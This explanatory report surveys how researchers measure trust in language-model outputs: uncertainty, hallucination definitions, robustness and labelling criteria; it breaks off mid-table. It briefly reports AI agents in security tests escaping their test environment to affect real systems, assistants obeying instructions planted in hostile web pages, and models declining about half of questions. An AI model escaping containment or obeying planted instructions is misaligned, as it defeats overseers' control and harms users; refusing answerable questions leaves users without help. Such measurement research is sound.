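# Measuring when AI outputs can be trusted: uncertainty, robustness and reliability

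## How three research fields ask whether an output can be trusted

Large language models, the programs behind AI assistants, tend to write just as smoothly when they are wrong as when they are right, so a user cannot tell from the wording which answers to rely on. Three research fields have developed measurements that bear on this problem. All three write about reliability and trust, but they measure different things. Researchers in hallucination detection look for generated content that is false or unsupported, often by estimating how uncertain the model is, though they disagree about what to check the content against. Researchers in adversarial robustness look for changes to an input that make a system fail. Evaluation researchers run systems through large sets of tasks and report how well they perform.

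A simple example helps show how the fields differ. An introductory brief on uncertainty from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, describes a conversation with ChatGPT from the period after its release in November 2022. The chatbot named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, switched to the sailfish, and then went back to the falcon. Both answers were wrong, since the falcon is a bird and the sailfish is a fish. The example is old, but it is useful because the mistake is obvious, and important errors rarely are.

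Someone deciding whether to rely on such an assistant might want to know whether this particular answer is likely to be wrong. Research on hallucination detection and uncertainty estimation addresses that question, and the switching is a clue because at most one of two conflicting answers can be right. The same person might worry that a misspelling, a rewording, or a line of text that an attacker has planted in a web page the assistant reads would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Robustness researchers study that problem. Or the person might ask how often the assistant is right, about animals or in general, and whether the test behind that figure really shows it. Evaluation research addresses those questions.

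### One output, the worst case and the average

These questions call for three different kinds of claim, none of which implies another. "The falcon answer is probably wrong" is a claim about a single output. A robustness result is a claim about the worst case, meaning the most damaging change within some permitted set. A score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks with a scoring rule, is an average over those tasks.

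Suppose an assistant answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. A question drawn at random from that set has a 90% chance of a right answer, but this figure doesn't identify the 100 failures or show how many of the 900 correct answers would survive a rewording of the question. Worst-case results are an equally poor guide to average accuracy. An assistant that replied "the falcon" to everything would be perfectly stable under rewording and almost always wrong. If the attacker is allowed to leave the input unchanged, the number of correct answers under attack is a minimum for the number correct on the same questions without an attack, but the true number may be anywhere above that minimum.

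Work on image classifiers gave clear evidence that a model can be accurate on average and still fail in the worst case. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained several small networks to recognize handwritten digits. Three of them mislabeled only 1.5% to 1.9% of the test images. The researchers then searched, image by image, for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. With changes that were hard to see, accuracy on the training images fell to 0%. Testing with random noise alone would have missed this weakness, because the networks still labeled about half of the images correctly when the noise was more than ten times as strong as these changes and left the digits hardly readable.

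Language models show a milder version of the same thing. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), tested 30 models and scored robustness by the worst result across a set of altered inputs, such as versions with typing errors. Accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated across models, but accuracy was a poor guide to the robustness of TNLG v2, a very large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, on a set of questions about stories. It was the third most accurate model on that task, yet its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% under the robustness measure. The alterations were not designed to attack a particular model, so a determined attacker could presumably have pushed the figure lower.

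A high confidence score on a single output does not protect against the worst case. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes small, deliberately chosen changes to an input that lead a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that someone can also manipulate the confidence score itself to hide errors or deny people service, while the system's accuracy stays high.

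### The parts of a trust measurement

The claims differ, but the measurements behind them can be divided into the same six parts. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, separates the target, the criterion and the metric. This report adds the score, the test conditions and the decision.

The target is the property a tester checks the output for. For the falcon answer, the target is correctness. If the user had attached an article about whales, the target might instead have been whether that article supports the answer. The criterion is the procedure that decides whether the output has the property: a comparison with a stored answer, a second model acting as judge, or a human reader. Of the 159 papers in the survey, 146 have correctness as a target, but their criteria differ and are often implicit. Some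 require the same words and others only the same meaning, so "10 cents" could fail against a stored answer of "$0.10" in one paper and pass in another.

The score is a number, usually some form of confidence, attached to an output before anyone has checked it. Some measurements don't need a score, but all have test conditions, which cover the choice of questions, how the tester presents them and any changes or attacks the test allows. Details that look minor can greatly change the result. When Liang, Bommasani and colleagues gave OPT, an open model from Meta, each answer choice of a multiple-choice test in a separate prompt, its accuracy was 79.1%. When they listed the choices together, as in an ordinary exam, its accuracy was 30.2%, close to what guessing would achieve.

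A metric then summarizes many checked outputs as one number, which helps in deciding how the system should respond. An assistant could withhold a doubtful answer, ask the user to clarify the question, or check its draft against a source. The simplest policy is selective answering, where the system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold.

| Part | Is this answer likely to be wrong? | Can a changed input make it wrong? | How often is the system right? |
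|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Correctness, or support from a given document | Correctness after the change | Usually correctness |
| Criterion | Reference answer, model judge or human reader | Often the label of the original input | Reference answer, model judge or human reader |
| Score | Confidence or uncertainty for each answer | Often none | Often none |
| Test conditions | Questions, and the method of drawing answers | Permitted changes; the attacker's knowledge and budget | Questions and prompt format |
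| Metric | How well the score tracks right and wrong | Accuracy after the change, or attack success rate | Share of correct answers |
| Decision | Show, withhold or check the answer | Add defenses or limit exposure | Choose or release a system |

### The basic terms

Researchers often use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably, but it is useful to distinguish them. Uncertainty is how spread out a model's possible answers are for a given input. If ten attempts at the marine mammal question produced six falcons and four sailfish, the spread would be considerable. Nobody can look up the true uncertainty, so an estimate of it can't be checked directly. Confidence is a number offered as the probability that a particular answer is correct, so it can be checked against the facts. A model can have little uncertainty and still be wrong. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues illustrate this with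 a small model that consistently gave the same wrong answer to a math question.

Calibration and discrimination are separate qualities of a confidence score. A score is well calibrated if the stated confidence matches the observed share of correct answers, so about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. If the assistant that answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly gave all 1,000 answers 90% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated on that test, but the score would be useless for finding the errors because right and wrong answers would have the same score.

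*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested whether the probability a classifier assigns to its chosen label could expose mistakes. It worked well for ranking answers. On handwritten digits, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen error 97% of the time, and on two sets of small color photographs the figures were 93% and 87%. But the probabilities themselves were badly misleading, averaging 86% on the digits the classifier got wrong and 91% when it was given random noise.

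Whether calibration or discrimination matters depends on the decision. An assistant that withholds the least certain tenth of its answers must rank them correctly, while a user who acts on a displayed "90%" needs that number to be accurate. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a system needs both when a confidence threshold determines whether it acts, abstains or hands the matter to a person. Improving calibration does not necessarily improve discrimination, because a correction can change the confidence scores without changing their order. Rabanser finds that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

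Robustness is how well a particular aspect of performance holds up under particular changes to the input or environment, and a claim of robustness needs to name both. The digit-recognition networks of 2013 stayed fairly accurate under random noise but failed under crafted changes, so calling them "robust" or "not robust" means little without naming the change.

Reliability means performing an intended function consistently under stated conditions over a stated period. Pan and colleagues argue that average benchmark accuracy measures capability, or what a system can do, and does not support a claim about dependable service. For example, if an assistant succeeds at a task 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, it has only about a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Pan and colleagues also say a system behaves reliably when it notices a gap in its reasoning and passes the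 question to a person, and they count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. A benchmark that records only right answers would mark the first case as a failure and the second as a success.

Trustworthiness is the least precise of these terms. It covers the properties that would justify relying on a system, but different sources, including official documents, list different properties.

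### Separate origins

Much of this vocabulary is older than language models. It comes from dependability engineering, the study of how computing systems fail and how to keep them working, where a joint committee began to settle the terminology in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". It also defines it as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This second definition is more practical, because every system fails sometimes and someone has to decide how much failure is too much. Reliability is one attribute of dependability, defined as "continuity of correct service", and robustness is dependability despite faults from outside the system. The paper defines trust as accepted dependence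 and adds that the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling, so by this definition people can trust a system that does not deserve it.

Avižienis and colleagues compared dependability with trustworthiness and judged the two essentially equivalent in their goals. They saw no consensus yet on how to measure them. Their scheme relies on a specification, a description of what the system should do, which engineers use to recognize failures. Such a description can be written for a telephone exchange, but nobody can write a complete one for an assistant that takes any question in any wording, so the later fields have each had to find a substitute.

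Adversarial robustness grew out of the 2013 experiments on image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network made its accuracy collapse and often fooled other networks too, including networks trained on different data. This meant that the weakness was not specific to one training run, and that an attacker might not need access to the system under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness to the largely linear way in which networks respond to their inputs, and used that idea to generate adversarial examples quickly and train a network on them. This work used the original image in place of a specification, because a change too small to alter what the picture shows should not change the label.

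In error detection, Hendrycks and Gimpel started from the problem that classifiers can fail silently, giving wrong answers with high probabilities. They made detecting such errors a shared task, with standard tests in vision, language and speech. The tests scored detection against an answer key and covered ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel left the detection of adversarial examples, which an attacker designs to cause errors, to a separate paper.

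HELM, in 2022, was a broad attempt to combine the three fields' approaches for language models. Before it, developers and researchers had tested the average model on 17.9% of the project's 16 core scenarios, and some prominent models had no test in common. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues raised the share to 96% and reported accuracy, calibration and robustness for the same tasks, along with fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They found no fixed relation between accuracy and calibration, since the more accurate models were worse calibrated on one multiple-choice test and better calibrated on another.

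*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a slimmer successor to the original benchmark, dropped calibration because many newer models no longer exposed their probabilities to outside testers. It also dropped the altered inputs because the simple robustness measures had closely tracked accuracy. Lack of access to probabilities has no bearing on whether calibration matters. Dropping the altered inputs is reasonable for ranking many models cheaply, but a test without them would have missed the fall from 72.6% to 38.9%. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the software framework behind both benchmarks, entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its documentation.

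## What counts as a failure

A failure rate depends on what the tester counts as a failure, and researchers often disagree about that. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A user supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general question answering might accept it because it is true. If they both graded a hundred replies like this one, the first could report a hallucination rate of 100% and the second a rate of zero, even though they agree about every fact.

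### Four targets

The November 2026 survey of uncertainty methods by Liang and colleagues sorts the properties that researchers check into four targets, which differ in what a tester has to look at. For correctness, the tester looks only at the output and checks whether it matches the true answer. For grounding, the tester has to look at the output, the supplied context and the model, because grounding covers both whether the context supports the output and whether the model used that context or relied on what it had learned in training.

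Underspecification is a property of the input alone. An input is underspecified if it has no valid answer, has more than one reasonable reading, or is unlike the inputs the model was built for. An output is faithful if it reflects the model's own knowledge or reasoning, so faithfulness depends on both the output and the model. A tester can check faithfulness without knowing the right answer, for example by comparing the confidence a model states in words with how consistently it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly.

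Few papers in the survey have targets other than correctness: 11 target grounding, 6 faithfulness and 3 underspecification. Most of the grounding methods check the model's internals for signs that it used the document, but researchers grade them against labels that record only whether the document supports the answer. Under these labels, an answer that the document happens to support counts as grounded even if the model didn't use the document.

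The word "faithfulness" is also ambiguous. As a target in the survey, it means agreement with the model's own knowledge, but in much of the hallucination literature it means agreement with a document. Liang and colleagues themselves use "faithfulness hallucination" for an output that conflicts with its context.

### What a hallucination is checked against

"Hallucination" originally meant something close to a robustness failure. Liu and colleagues trace the term to machine translation research around 2019, where changing an input sentence could make a system produce an unrelated translation. Summarization researchers then used the word for any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. As models began answering questions without a source document, the meaning widened to include fluent but false statements.

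*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives exact rules for two of these meanings. Both treat an answer as a set of claims and compare each claim, c, with a reference, R.

- Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if R fails to support at least one claim (R ⊭ c).
- Under factual correctness, an answer is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts R (R ⊨ ¬c), or is a specific claim, such as a date or a name, that is untrue.

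Under both reference faithfulness and factual correctness, a correct answer on its own is acceptable, and an answer that contradicts the reference or adds a false detail is a hallucination. The two rules differ when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference leaves out. If the stored answer is "Paris" and the model writes "Paris, on the Seine", the answer is a hallucination under reference faithfulness but not under factual correctness.

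A supplied document can also be wrong. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) holds that the model must follow the document anyway. If the document says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, the answer counts as a hallucination even though it is true. This rule makes sense for a summary of a contract, where a silent correction would misreport what the parties signed, but less sense for someone who just wants to know when Google was founded.

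*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, adds the model's training data as another reference for judging output. It defines an intrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the input, and an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data. It treats false output as a separate problem of factuality. In one of its examples, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer was false, but it was not a hallucination because it agreed with the training data.

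They draw the distinction partly because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure prevents fabrication but adds no knowledge, while correcting an outdated answer requires new information. They also argue that the truth can be controversial or hard to establish, whereas training data provides a reference internal to the model.

This definition has drawbacks for anyone deciding whether to trust an answer. Bang and colleagues exempt any statement that some part of the training data supports, so a model that repeats a common myth does not count as hallucinating. Because outsiders rarely have access to the full training data, the benchmark uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for it, and uses invented things, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, as topics outside the training data. Its short-answer test compares outputs with answers drawn from Wikipedia, much as a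 test of factuality would.

The remaining reference is what the model can be shown to know. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define a hallucination as a wrong answer given without any expression of doubt. They then vary the question's wording, the instructions and the sampling settings. If any variation produces the right answer, the model had access to the knowledge but misapplied it, and they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, they call it a confabulation. This reverses the usual robustness test by looking for a variation that corrects a wrong answer rather than one that breaks a correct answer. They still judge correctness against a stored answer, and the classification depends on how many variations they try, because an extra one can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

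Researchers disagree about whether a hallucination must be confident. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language model applications, rejects confidence as the defining property because a model may hedge a supported claim and assert an unsupported one. It also counts accurate answers that miss the question and breaches of ethical norms as hallucinations. It concludes that definitions differ too much for anyone to defend a pooled estimate of how often models hallucinate.

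### Whether a single definition settles the matter

Liu and colleagues propose a definition meant to cover all the earlier ones. An evaluator first specifies three things:

- a reference world, which is whatever counts as the truth for the task;
- a view, which is the part of that world the model can see;
- a conflict policy, which decides which source wins when two disagree.

Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output is a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

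Under this definition, the model's reply in the Holmes example is false if the passage is the reference world and true if the real world is. Both researchers could adopt the definition and still disagree about which reference to use. Liu and colleagues largely accept this. They acknowledge that conflict policies can be subjective and that general question answering has no complete reference world, so evaluators must use a bounded, dated one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. Stating the reference still helps, because readers are less likely to mistake scores from benchmarks with different references for rival measurements of the same thing.

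The definition also doesn't fully match the older ones. In an example about the fictional country of Freedonia, a model invents a population of two million. Liu and colleagues label that claim unknown because no document confirms or contradicts it, and under their definition an unknown claim is not a hallucination. A researcher who studies summaries would call it a hallucination because the source doesn't support it. An evaluator can recover the older meaning by adding a rule that the document is complete, so that any claim missing from it counts as false, but evaluators can differ on whether to add that rule.

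An agent (a model that takes actions as well as writing text) hallucinates when it tries to click a button that is not on the page. If it reads the page correctly but chooses a bad plan, it has made a planning error, which falls outside the definition of hallucination.

The stricter definition from Kim and colleagues has a different weakness, which lies in how they apply it. They give each question a single label based on the responses to all its variations. If a model answers the original question confidently but wrongly, never gets it right, and says "I don't know" under one variation, the question is labelled "expressed uncertainty", which they do not count as hallucination. Adding one instruction that invited the model to admit uncertainty cut confabulations from 36% to 4% of the incorrectly answered questions, and raised expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. Their results therefore partly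 reflect how much the model was encouraged to express doubt.

### Failure in robustness and reliability engineering

Robustness researchers compare a system's behavior before and after a change. In the early image experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, a failure was a wrong label on a picture that looked unchanged to a person. A tester can count as failures either the answers that are wrong after the change or the answers that differ from the original ones. An assistant that gives the same wrong answer both times fails only by the first standard. Under either standard, the change must not alter the right answer. Replacing "fastest marine mammal" with "fastest fish" in a question would not test robustness, because the right answer would change.

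For assistants trained to refuse some requests, robustness researchers also count compliance with a harmful request as a failure, even if the output is accurate. Accurate instructions for building a weapon would pass a check for hallucinations, but they are more dangerous than inaccurate ones.

Reliability engineers use a wider definition. Pan and colleagues count both incorrect outcomes and unacceptable processes, including privacy breaches, unauthorized actions and unsafe use of tools. They define failure within a stated operating envelope, which sets out the intended users, the expected inputs, the tools, how far conditions may drift, and any attacks the system should withstand. The envelope partly replaces the complete specification that nobody can write for a general assistant. It also determines whether reliability includes adversarial robustness. An assistant that obeys instructions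 in a hostile web page is unreliable if the envelope includes such pages; otherwise, that behavior has no bearing on the reliability claim.

In one example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The resulting action is wrong, but checking each component separately can miss the failure because no single component appears to have failed. Pan and colleagues also discuss security tests in which AI agents found a way out of their test environment and affected real systems. An agent could do that without making a false statement, so measuring the hallucination rate would not detect it.

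### One outdated answer under each definition

Suppose that in December 2026 a user gives an assistant a magazine article from 2022 and asks where the most recent Summer Olympics took place. The article names Tokyo, and the assistant answers "Tokyo". That answer has been wrong since the Paris Games of 2024.

| What the tester checks | Reference | Is "Tokyo" a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, in the survey by Liang and colleagues | The world today | Yes |
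| Grounding, in the same survey | The article, and the model's use of it | No, if the model relied on the article |
| Underspecification, in the same survey | The question | The question is arguably at fault, since it could mean "today" or "according to the article" |
| Faithfulness, in the same survey | The model's own knowledge | Arguably yes, if the model knows about the Paris Games |
| Hallucination, as defined by Bang and colleagues | The article and the training data | No |
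| Hallucination, as defined by Kim and colleagues | A stored answer, and responses to other wordings | Usually yes, if the stored answer is "Paris" |
| Hallucination, as defined by Liu and colleagues | The evaluator's choice | No if the article takes priority, yes if today's facts do |
| Robustness | The assistant's answer without the article | Yes, if it would otherwise say "Paris" and the test permits adding an old article |
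| Reliability, as defined by Pan and colleagues | The intended function and the envelope | Yes, if the system should give current facts and the envelope includes old documents |

The useful label depends on the task. "Tokyo" is right for someone summarizing the article, since "Paris" would misreport the source, but wrong for someone planning a quiz. A developer who trains a model to stay closer to its documents could therefore improve its score for faithfulness to the source while lowering its score for factual accuracy. Liu and colleagues make the same point about models that improve on tests of summaries while becoming less accurate about the world.

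These choices also affect research on detection. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 ways of estimating uncertainty on four sets of tasks, each with its own definition of failure. The link between uncertainty and failure was often weak and varied widely by task and model.

In one of the four sets, an answer can count as a failure without containing a false statement. The score for a long answer is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports and R is the number of supported claims divided by a quota of 32. When they test error detection, Agnimo and colleagues count any answer that scores below 0.5 as an error. An answer with ten claims, all supported, has P = 1 and R = 10/32, so it scores about 0.48 and counts as an error because it makes too few claims.

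### How researchers class refusals

A reply of "I don't know" contains no false claim about the subject, but it leaves the question unanswered. Researchers classify such replies differently. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) puts refusals and hallucinations under one label because its aim is to find a correct answer where one exists. In *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark for hallucination detectors, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) label refusals separately and exclude them when scoring the detectors. Pan and colleagues count a well-founded refusal as a success.

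Even a single benchmark can treat refusals in opposite ways. Bang and colleagues record a "false refusal" when a model declines to answer a question about facts from Wikipedia, because they assume the answer was in its training data. They count declining as correct when the question is about an invented animal or bookstore.

The choice can reverse a comparison between models. On the Wikipedia questions, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, refused 83% of the time and answered 9% of all questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 4% and answered 53% correctly. Bang and colleagues divide wrong answers by attempted answers. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests the memory of healthcare assistants, uses a "hallucination rate" that divides wrong answers by all unsuccessful responses, including refusals. Applying these and two other plausible formulas to the same results gives very different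 pictures:

| Formula | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers ÷ attempted answers | 48% | 45% |
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 8% | 43% |
| Wrong answers and refusals ÷ all questions | 91% | 47% |
| Wrong answers ÷ wrong answers and refusals | 9% | 91% |

The models look about equally prone to error when they attempt an answer. GPT-4o looks far worse when judged by how many wrong answers a user will see, but far better if the user needs an answer every time. The last formula describes how a model fails but not how often. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and one incorrectly would have a rate of 100%.

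*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of linked facts, reports refusals as a third category, which makes the trade-off visible. Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B each gave responses that matched the reference descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated less often (30.0% versus 58.7%) because it declined far more questions. Models can also decline too often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions.

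Counting refusals as hallucinations can also inflate a hallucination detector's measured performance. Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors and found that, on average, they gave higher hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty (0.61) than to confabulations (0.54) or semantic illusions (0.43). If refusals count as hallucinations, flagging a reply counts as a success even when the model has already told the user that it is unsure. Users need more help with confident errors, which these detectors scored lower.

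To tell a justified refusal from an unhelpful one, an evaluator must know whether the system could have answered. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) addresses this by fixing in advance what information the model has and judging whether the response is appropriate to it. For example, if a supplied document omits a value, inventing one is a failure. Such tests need a label for the question as well as the answer.

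## How answers are labelled right or wrong

After choosing a target, such as correctness, a tester still has to label thousands of answers. The labelling criterion affects how good a confidence score looks, because researchers grade the score by how well it separates answers labelled right from those labelled wrong. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Labelling mistakes can make the AUROC too high or too low.

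### From matching words to comparing meanings

Exact match is the simplest criterion. A program typically strips capitals and punctuation from the model's answer and a stored reference answer, then checks whether they are identical. This works for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but it marks a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently. A looser version searches for the reference anywhere in the output. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRIFT*, a paper on a hallucination detector, that this can also mislabel answers, because a model may mention the right answer while reasoning and then settle on a different one.

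ROUGE, a measure from 2004 for grading summaries, gives partial credit for shared words. The common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference, even if other words come between them. If that series has L words, the model's answer has n and the reference has m, precision is L/n, recall is L/m, and the combined score is F1 = 2L/(n + m). A threshold turns the score into a label. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, any answer that scores lower counts as wrong.

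Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give three examples of how this misleads. The formula yields these scores for them:

| Question | Reference | Model's answer | F1 | Label at 0.3 | Better label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of *Pride and Prejudice* | 1813 | A 12-word sentence ending in "1813" | 0.15 | Wrong | Right |
| Something a topographic map shows | Relief | Elevation | 0 | Wrong | Right |
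| Length of a television season | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | Right | Wrong |

The first kind of error was the most common. When the reference is a single word, an answer that contains it can be at most three words long to pass at a threshold of 0.5, five words at 0.3, and 19 words at 0.1. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier studies had used thresholds across this range, so they differed in how long an answer could be and still be labelled correct.

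A tester can avoid the length penalty by using recall alone, which ignores n. But a model could then pass by listing several answers with the right one among them. The tester can also convert both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure how close the lists are. This handles paraphrases better, but the tester still has to pick a threshold.

Entailment models assess meaning more directly. They are usually small language models trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The result can depend on the direction of the test. The answer "Paris, on the Seine" passes if the tester checks whether it implies the reference answer "Paris", but fails if the tester checks whether the reference implies it, as the rule of reference faithfulness requires. AlignScore, a related model, was trained on seven kinds of task, including entailment, paraphrase and fact verification.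 It produces a score, so testers again have to choose a threshold.

A large language model can also act as judge. The tester gives it the question, the reference answer and the answer being tested, and asks for a label. A judge can accept a paraphrase and ignore harmless extra words, and it usually needs no threshold, but its labels depend on the judge model and the prompt. Some specialist judges return a score instead. Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, used a medical judge called GREEN, which rates clinical accuracy from 0 to 1, and strictly counted any score below 1 as a hallucination. Five models that answered questions about endoscopy images had hallucination rates of 44% to 77%. A lower cut-off could have reduced those rates without any change in the answers.

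Researchers check the other criteria against human annotation, though annotators don't always judge whether an answer is true. Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers, and told them to judge only whether the answer meant the same as the reference, without using outside research or personal knowledge. If a reference was out of date, an annotator who followed these instructions would have rejected a correct answer.

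In that study, the model judge and AlignScore agreed best with the annotators, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold that required the whole reference to appear. Most of the word-overlap and similarity scores that earlier studies used did poorly, and with badly chosen thresholds some agreed with the annotators no better than chance. The best threshold also varied between datasets, so tuning it once would not have been enough.

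### Changing only the criterion

Janiak and colleagues tested how existing hallucination detectors perform when the labels come from a different criterion. They used questions from NQ-Open (3,610 real Google searches), TriviaQA (3,842 trivia questions) and SQuAD (4,150 reading-comprehension questions, given without their passages). Two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, answered the questions. Each model produced one answer per question for grading and ten additional, more varied answers for the detectors that compare repeated attempts.

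The researchers labelled the answers twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as judge. The judge could also mark an answer as a refusal, and the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations.

To see which criterion was closer to human judgment, they had three annotators mark each of 200 Mistral answers to NQ-Open. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.799 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). The counts below are calculated from the study's reported rates, assuming that the annotators judged 70 of the 200 answers wrong.

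| | ROUGE-L | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers labelled wrong | 167 | 91 |
| Of these, wrong according to people | 67 | 67 |
| Precision | 0.401 | 0.736 |
| Recall | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Agreement with people (kappa) | 0.142 | 0.723 |

ROUGE-L and the judge each accepted only three of the 70 wrong answers. But ROUGE-L rejected 100 of the 130 answers that people accepted, while the judge rejected 24.

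The researchers chose the 200 answers to include cases where the two criteria disagreed. At least one criterion must be wrong in every such case, so both error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary answers. ROUGE-L's precision across all the answers, measured against the judge's labels, was 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama.

The choice of criterion also changed how accurate the models appeared. On NQ-Open, Llama scored 24.2% and Mistral 7.8% by ROUGE-L, but 43.2% and 39.0% by the judge. When the researchers added five examples of short answers to the prompt, Mistral's accuracy rose to 20.9% by ROUGE-L but fell to 35.8% by the judge. The examples apparently made Mistral's answers fit the expected format without making more of them correct.

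The detectors' ranking also changed. In the table, perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. EigenScore and eRank use the model's internal activations. The detector in the last row uses only the length of the answer.

| Detector (Mistral, NQ-Open) | AUROC with ROUGE-L labels | AUROC with judge labels |
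|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Semantic entropy ranked last of the five under ROUGE-L and first under the judge. Perplexity's AUROC fell the most among the established detectors, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues call this a 45.9% drop, but they divide the difference by the lower value. Dividing by the starting value gives a drop of about 31%. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, perplexity lost about three-quarters of its apparent advantage over guessing.

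Not every score fell this much. For Llama on the same questions, perplexity's score barely changed (0.709 to 0.700), and on TriviaQA the score for Llama's semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832. ROUGE-L had overstated how well some detectors worked and understated others.

### Why length distorts the comparison

Under ROUGE-L, the best detector in the table measured only answer length. Janiak and colleagues found that answers of more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words) consistently scored below the 0.3 threshold, whether or not they were true. EigenScore and eRank also correlated strongly with length (0.76 to 0.89 across the two models). In another experiment, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding information. After four repetitions, the measured AUROC on NQ-Open had risen from 0.852 to 0.964.

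Wrong answers did tend to be longer, so length still had an AUROC of 0.634 when the judge labelled the answers. The researchers suggest that a model may elaborate to keep a false answer coherent, or that one mistake may lead to others. A detector that picks up on length can therefore be useful, but a criterion that penalises length regardless of truth will exaggerate the detector's usefulness.

Santilli and colleagues found the same problem in a broader comparison of eight uncertainty methods, seven criteria, four datasets and four models. Scores based only on length were competitive when word overlap or text similarity supplied the labels, but ranked last when AlignScore or the model judge did.

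Some uncertainty methods depend on answer length by construction. A model assigns each token a probability below 1, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, while twenty give 0.12, so the longer answer looks less certain even though the model was equally sure of every token. If ROUGE-L also marks the longer answer wrong, the method appears to have found an error. This may explain why the probability of the whole answer ranked so well in an earlier benchmark.

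### What label errors do to a score

Labelling errors are less damaging when they are independent of the confidence score, because they then blur the result in a predictable way. Independence here means that, among the answers that are really right, the wrongly labelled ones have the same spread of confidence scores as the others, and likewise among the answers that are really wrong. Let a be the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that are really right.

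To calculate the observed AUROC, take one answer from each labelled group and ask how often the one labelled right has the higher confidence. Suppose that the true AUROC is 0.80, a is 0.2 and b is 0.1. There are four kinds of pair:

| Answer labelled right is really | Answer labelled wrong is really | Share of pairs | Chance that the first has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
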